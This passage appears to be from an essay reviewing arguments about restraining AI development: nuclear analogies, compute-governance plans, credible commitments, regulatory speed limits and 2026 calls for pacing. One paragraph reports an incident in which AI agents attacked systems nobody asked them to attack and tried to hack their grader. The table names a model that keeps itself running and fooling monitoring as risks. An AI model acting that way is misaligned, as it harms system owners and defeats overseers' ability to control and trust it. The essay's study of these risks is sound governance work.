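### Which technologies resemble AI?

Maas's outside view requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to inform a judgement about a new one. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, groups AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press, which spread through the economy and make other inventions possible. In his book *The Coming Wave*, he argues that such technologies always spread in the end. By his account, the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave way.

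Harrison replies that the long run can be very long, and that even a short pause might be valuable. This is a good argument for delay, but a weaker one for restraint in Maas's sense, which is supposed to last indefinitely.

Harrison also argues that a technology can resemble AI in what it does but be easier or harder to restrain. Individual tinkerers developed the printing press and much of electricity, while a handful of very rich companies are developing advanced AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. He is right that this difference matters, but it doesn't clearly make AI easier to restrain. A government can find a handful of companies more easily than every tinkerer, but the companies have far more money and may have the government's support.

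Erdil and Besiroglu also compare incentives but are more pessimistic. They think AI offers much larger economic gains than nuclear energy and possibly an overwhelming military advantage, so they expect its regulation to look more like nuclear arms control, which has been patchy, than like the regulation of nuclear energy. Korzekwa's doubt is similar, since he expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of nuclear power or geoengineering.

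Cases can also differ in how much restraint is enough. Korzekwa points out that someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so blocking most of them achieves most of the goal. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, blocking most such systems might achieve very little. A past case that counts as a success could therefore be a failure by the standard that applies to such AI systems.

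The same dispute appears in research that compares AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses everywhere. They add that software is harder to detect than nuclear material and that private companies play a much larger part in developing AI.

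Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can be useful without close similarity. It offers concepts for thinking about rivalry, such as deterrence, and warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. And because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of the bomb, people can discuss equally radical proposals for AI without seeming absurd.

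All of this supports Maas's view that restraint is worth studying, but not his claim that it is likelier than it looks. The success rate for one group of technologies tells us about another only if the two groups are alike in the ways that affect success. Some of the writers Hatz reviews are wary even of drawing lessons from nuclear history, because it happened only once and nobody can rerun it with different choices.

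## What does the record imply for AI, and how do its conditions look in 2026?

Maas names three features that seem to have helped a state or company give up a technology on its own: the work was slow, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way; a single institution was firmly in charge; or the public disliked the technology. In 2022 he judged these features to be absent or weaker in AI, and the first two still look absent or weaker in 2026.

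AI companies sell each stage of their work. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reportedly just filed for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Investors are also paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026).

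Profitable stages of development do help restraint in one way that Maas doesn't discuss. A government that stopped companies from training more powerful AI could let everyone keep using the models they already had, whereas a state that cancels a missile halfway through development gets little for the money it spent.

AI's own history includes a research programme controlled by a single institution. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative to develop "machines that think". By Maas's account, it cancelled the programme in the early 1990s and moved the money to more applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. DARPA could do this alone because it was paying for the work. It seems to have wanted more useful results, and Maas gives no sign that it feared thinking machines. The decision didn't bind anyone else, and private companies later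 pursued the same goal with their own money.

No single agency could do that now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris in November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

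Public aversion may have grown. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026, and its supporters included economists and diplomats as well as AI scientists. Pope Leo XIV has called for politics "capable of slowing things down". But prominent people's views may differ from the wider public's. Barnett expects public opinion to be divided. People who rely on AI for work or company may oppose restrictions, while others may demand them because of job losses or misuse.

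### What could lawyers change?

Maas's suggestions beyond treaties concern policymakers' views of AI, relations between institutions, and investment in hardware. He describes each in only a phrase, so the examples here are not his.

Perceptions matter. American officials put less into radiological weapons partly because they knew little about the Soviet programme. With AI, evidence of danger has started to change minds. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this as one of two reasons he now wants to slow down. The other is that AI has begun to speed up AI development. Laws requiring companies to report such incidents would get this kind of evidence to policymakers sooner.

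Institutions can also block a technology because of who gets the blame, as medical ethics boards did with vaccine challenge trials. For AI, Amodei proposes outside evaluators, who would have less power than an ethics board because they couldn't refuse permission. They would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents, rather like the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

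The hardware suggestion relies on the history of neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie today's AI. Maas thinks they may have arrived decades late because a hardware lottery favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for reasoning. If so, hardware can delay a powerful idea for decades without any ban. But nobody planned that delay, and researchers spent it working on another kind of AI. A government that wanted to cause such a delay deliberately would have to guess which approach was dangerous, then get chipmakers to refuse to sell to some of their best customers.

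In his 2025 book, Maas again treats AI's path as something human choices shape. The hardware lottery supports that claim, but it gives less support to the idea that people can control the path, because a technology's path can depend on people's decisions without anyone being able to steer it.

### Could governments still stop together?

Maas also thought AI lacked many of the features that had made coordinated bans on weapons possible. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks the narrower question of whether the major governments could still stop AI development if they decided that going further was too dangerous.

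He considers a plan in which governments ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would:

- move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres;
- track new chips from the factory;
- restrict research that would let people train powerful models with less computation, or on scattered chips;
- inspect one another.

People could go on using existing models. The plan focuses on training because AI is easiest to detect at that stage. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards.

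Some facts favour the plan. A few factories make nearly all the best AI chips, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and the United States and China dominate the field. The inspections also have a precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

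Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods keep getting more efficient | AI chips spread too widely to track | Someone learns to fool the monitoring |
| A new approach makes limits on training ineffective | Governments can't track the production of new chips | AI companies gain too much influence |
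| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Developers learn to train across many small clusters | States refuse inspections |
| Someone releases such a model | Restrictions on research fail | States fail to deter or punish violations |
| Someone releases a model that can keep itself running | Society comes to depend on AI | |
| | Geopolitical changes make agreement harder | |

Maas thinks most of the obstacles that skeptics raised in 2022 are reversible. States that refuse to cooperate, for example, can change their minds about inspections. Improvements in training methods are irreversible because people can't unlearn them.

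Better methods also make the limit less effective over time. Estimates suggest that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slowest rate, the same job would take about 400 chips after five years. At the fastest, it would take fewer than 30 after two years, and inspectors would have little chance of finding them.

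Once a dangerous model exists, a company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training. Governments would therefore have to watch the small clusters that could run the model, as well as the large ones that could train its successor.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a directly harmful one. By that standard the window may already be closing fast, because Amodei says that AI's growing ability to build AI has been the main cause of faster progress since about the summer of 2026. It is unclear how much help counts as substantial. Barnett accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early, for instance by requiring new chips to report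 their location and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. These measures seem sensible if they are as cheap as he thinks. But his ratings are judgements, much like the ones in Maas's longlist, and it is hard to act on "soon" without an estimated date.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) raises the more basic objection that governments could not enforce a pause on a large and powerful state that refused to comply, even if they could reliably detect cheating. It adds that a pause that did work would require surveillance of computing worldwide. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would also be worried enough to punish others, in extreme cases by military force. That might work against a small state, but it would not help if only Washington or only Beijing were frightened,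 so the plan depends on both being convinced at about the same time.

### Would rivals believe a promise?

Even governments that wanted to hold back would worry about what a rival might do with a lead. Patell and Guest (2026) study one version of this worry in *Demonstrating Restraint*, though they use "restraint" in a different sense from Maas. In their paper, it means the United States choosing not to threaten other countries' survival with AI far more powerful than anyone else's. If rivals didn't believe the United States would show this restraint, they might start a war to stop it from building such AI.

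Promises of this kind are hard to make credible because a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Intentions also change, because new leaders take office and power may change those already in office.

The timing of a cost matters as well as its size. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by breaking a promise not to exploit its lead. If it spent 30 now to prove its good intentions, it would still gain 100 by breaking the promise later, because the 30 would be gone either way. If it instead deposited 120 that it would lose only by breaking the promise, breaking it would leave the government 20 worse off. Patell and Guest consider such deposits one of the more promising options, though they are speculative and the gains might be too large for any deposit to outweigh. Ordinary public promises look even weaker, because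 American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefits.

A country could also try to make the threat impossible, for example by building AI systems that always refuse to help with it. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to be sure there were no secret systems without the safeguard.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether AI could ever give one country such dominance and so need less reassurance.

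Maas's kind of restraint avoids part of the problem, since a country that has not built the technology has no overwhelming advantage to abuse. But the country still has to show that it isn't building the technology in secret, which requires the same chip tracking that Barnett wants.

### What is gained by waiting?

Governments may not know whether they want to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what a regulator should do when a technology might be good or bad and nobody can undo its spread. Scaling it up reveals its effects but risks spreading something dangerous, while waiting can also reveal problems but postpones the benefits.

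In their model, one company decides how far to scale the technology in each period. If society's payoff is *v*, the company's is *g(v)*, where *g* is a rising curve that never gets less steep. The company therefore takes an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm, so it will accept risks that society would not.

Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself, and doesn't tax or penalise anything below it. The company may know more than she does, so if it goes slower than the cap despite its greater appetite for risk, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits from its caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows.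 With a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive limit is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

Limiting how fast a technology is scaled up only delays it, but the delay keeps restraint possible. A society that scales up slowly can still stop if it gets bad news about the technology, because it isn't yet committed to what a rapid scale-up would have built.

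Waiting may not always be worth it, though. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Their verdict on 2023 may be right, but it relies partly on hindsight, and a good outcome doesn't show that the decision to continue was wise.

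The model also has only one company and one regulator. It explains why a country might want to go slowly, but it leaves out rivals that won't slow down, which were the skeptics' main reason for doubting restraint.

### Who held back in 2026?

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned in a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, that AI systems might soon design their own successors with little human help. It argued that "the option to slow or temporarily pause" this work would be valuable (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

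Anthropic did not stop anything itself. It warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). This is exactly the unilateral problem the skeptics described, and Anthropic is one of the companies that would have to solve it. The company promised to research systems that would let developers check that others had really stopped or slowed, in a passage quoted in Sloan's *The architecture of a pause* (2026).

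In the same month, the US government ordered that foreign nationals be blocked from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Much like an export control, the order restricted who could use the models but didn't stop Anthropic from building more. It may even have encouraged competitors. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) cited it as proof that Europe urgently needed its own technology.

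Companies can also withhold their own models. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

But withholding one model is not restraint in Maas's sense. That would mean deciding not to build or release models of a certain kind at all, and keeping to that decision when a better version was ready. A company that shelves a model for failing safety tests, then releases a safer successor two months later, has not given up the technology. Shelving a model also leaves it on the company's computers, so by Barnett's reasoning it achieves less than never training it.

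Amodei's September essay called for slower progress, while Anthropic's June statement had called only for the option of it. He proposed embedded evaluators, limits agreed between companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also backed the idea (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). She said she would invite the main companies to discuss how to support it (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026).

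In November Amodei proposed writing speed limits into law to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Governments have asked for less than this. On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. None of these measures would directly slow AI down, but the institution could do some of the checking that a later agreement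 would need.

By the next day 21 countries had signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). France did sign the Paris declaration in November, along with five other states. Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publishing the non-sensitive results.

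The United States and China were missing from that list too. But the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei mentions in a footnote. The hotline involves the two countries whose agreement Barnett's plan needs most, though it doesn't oblige either government to slow down.
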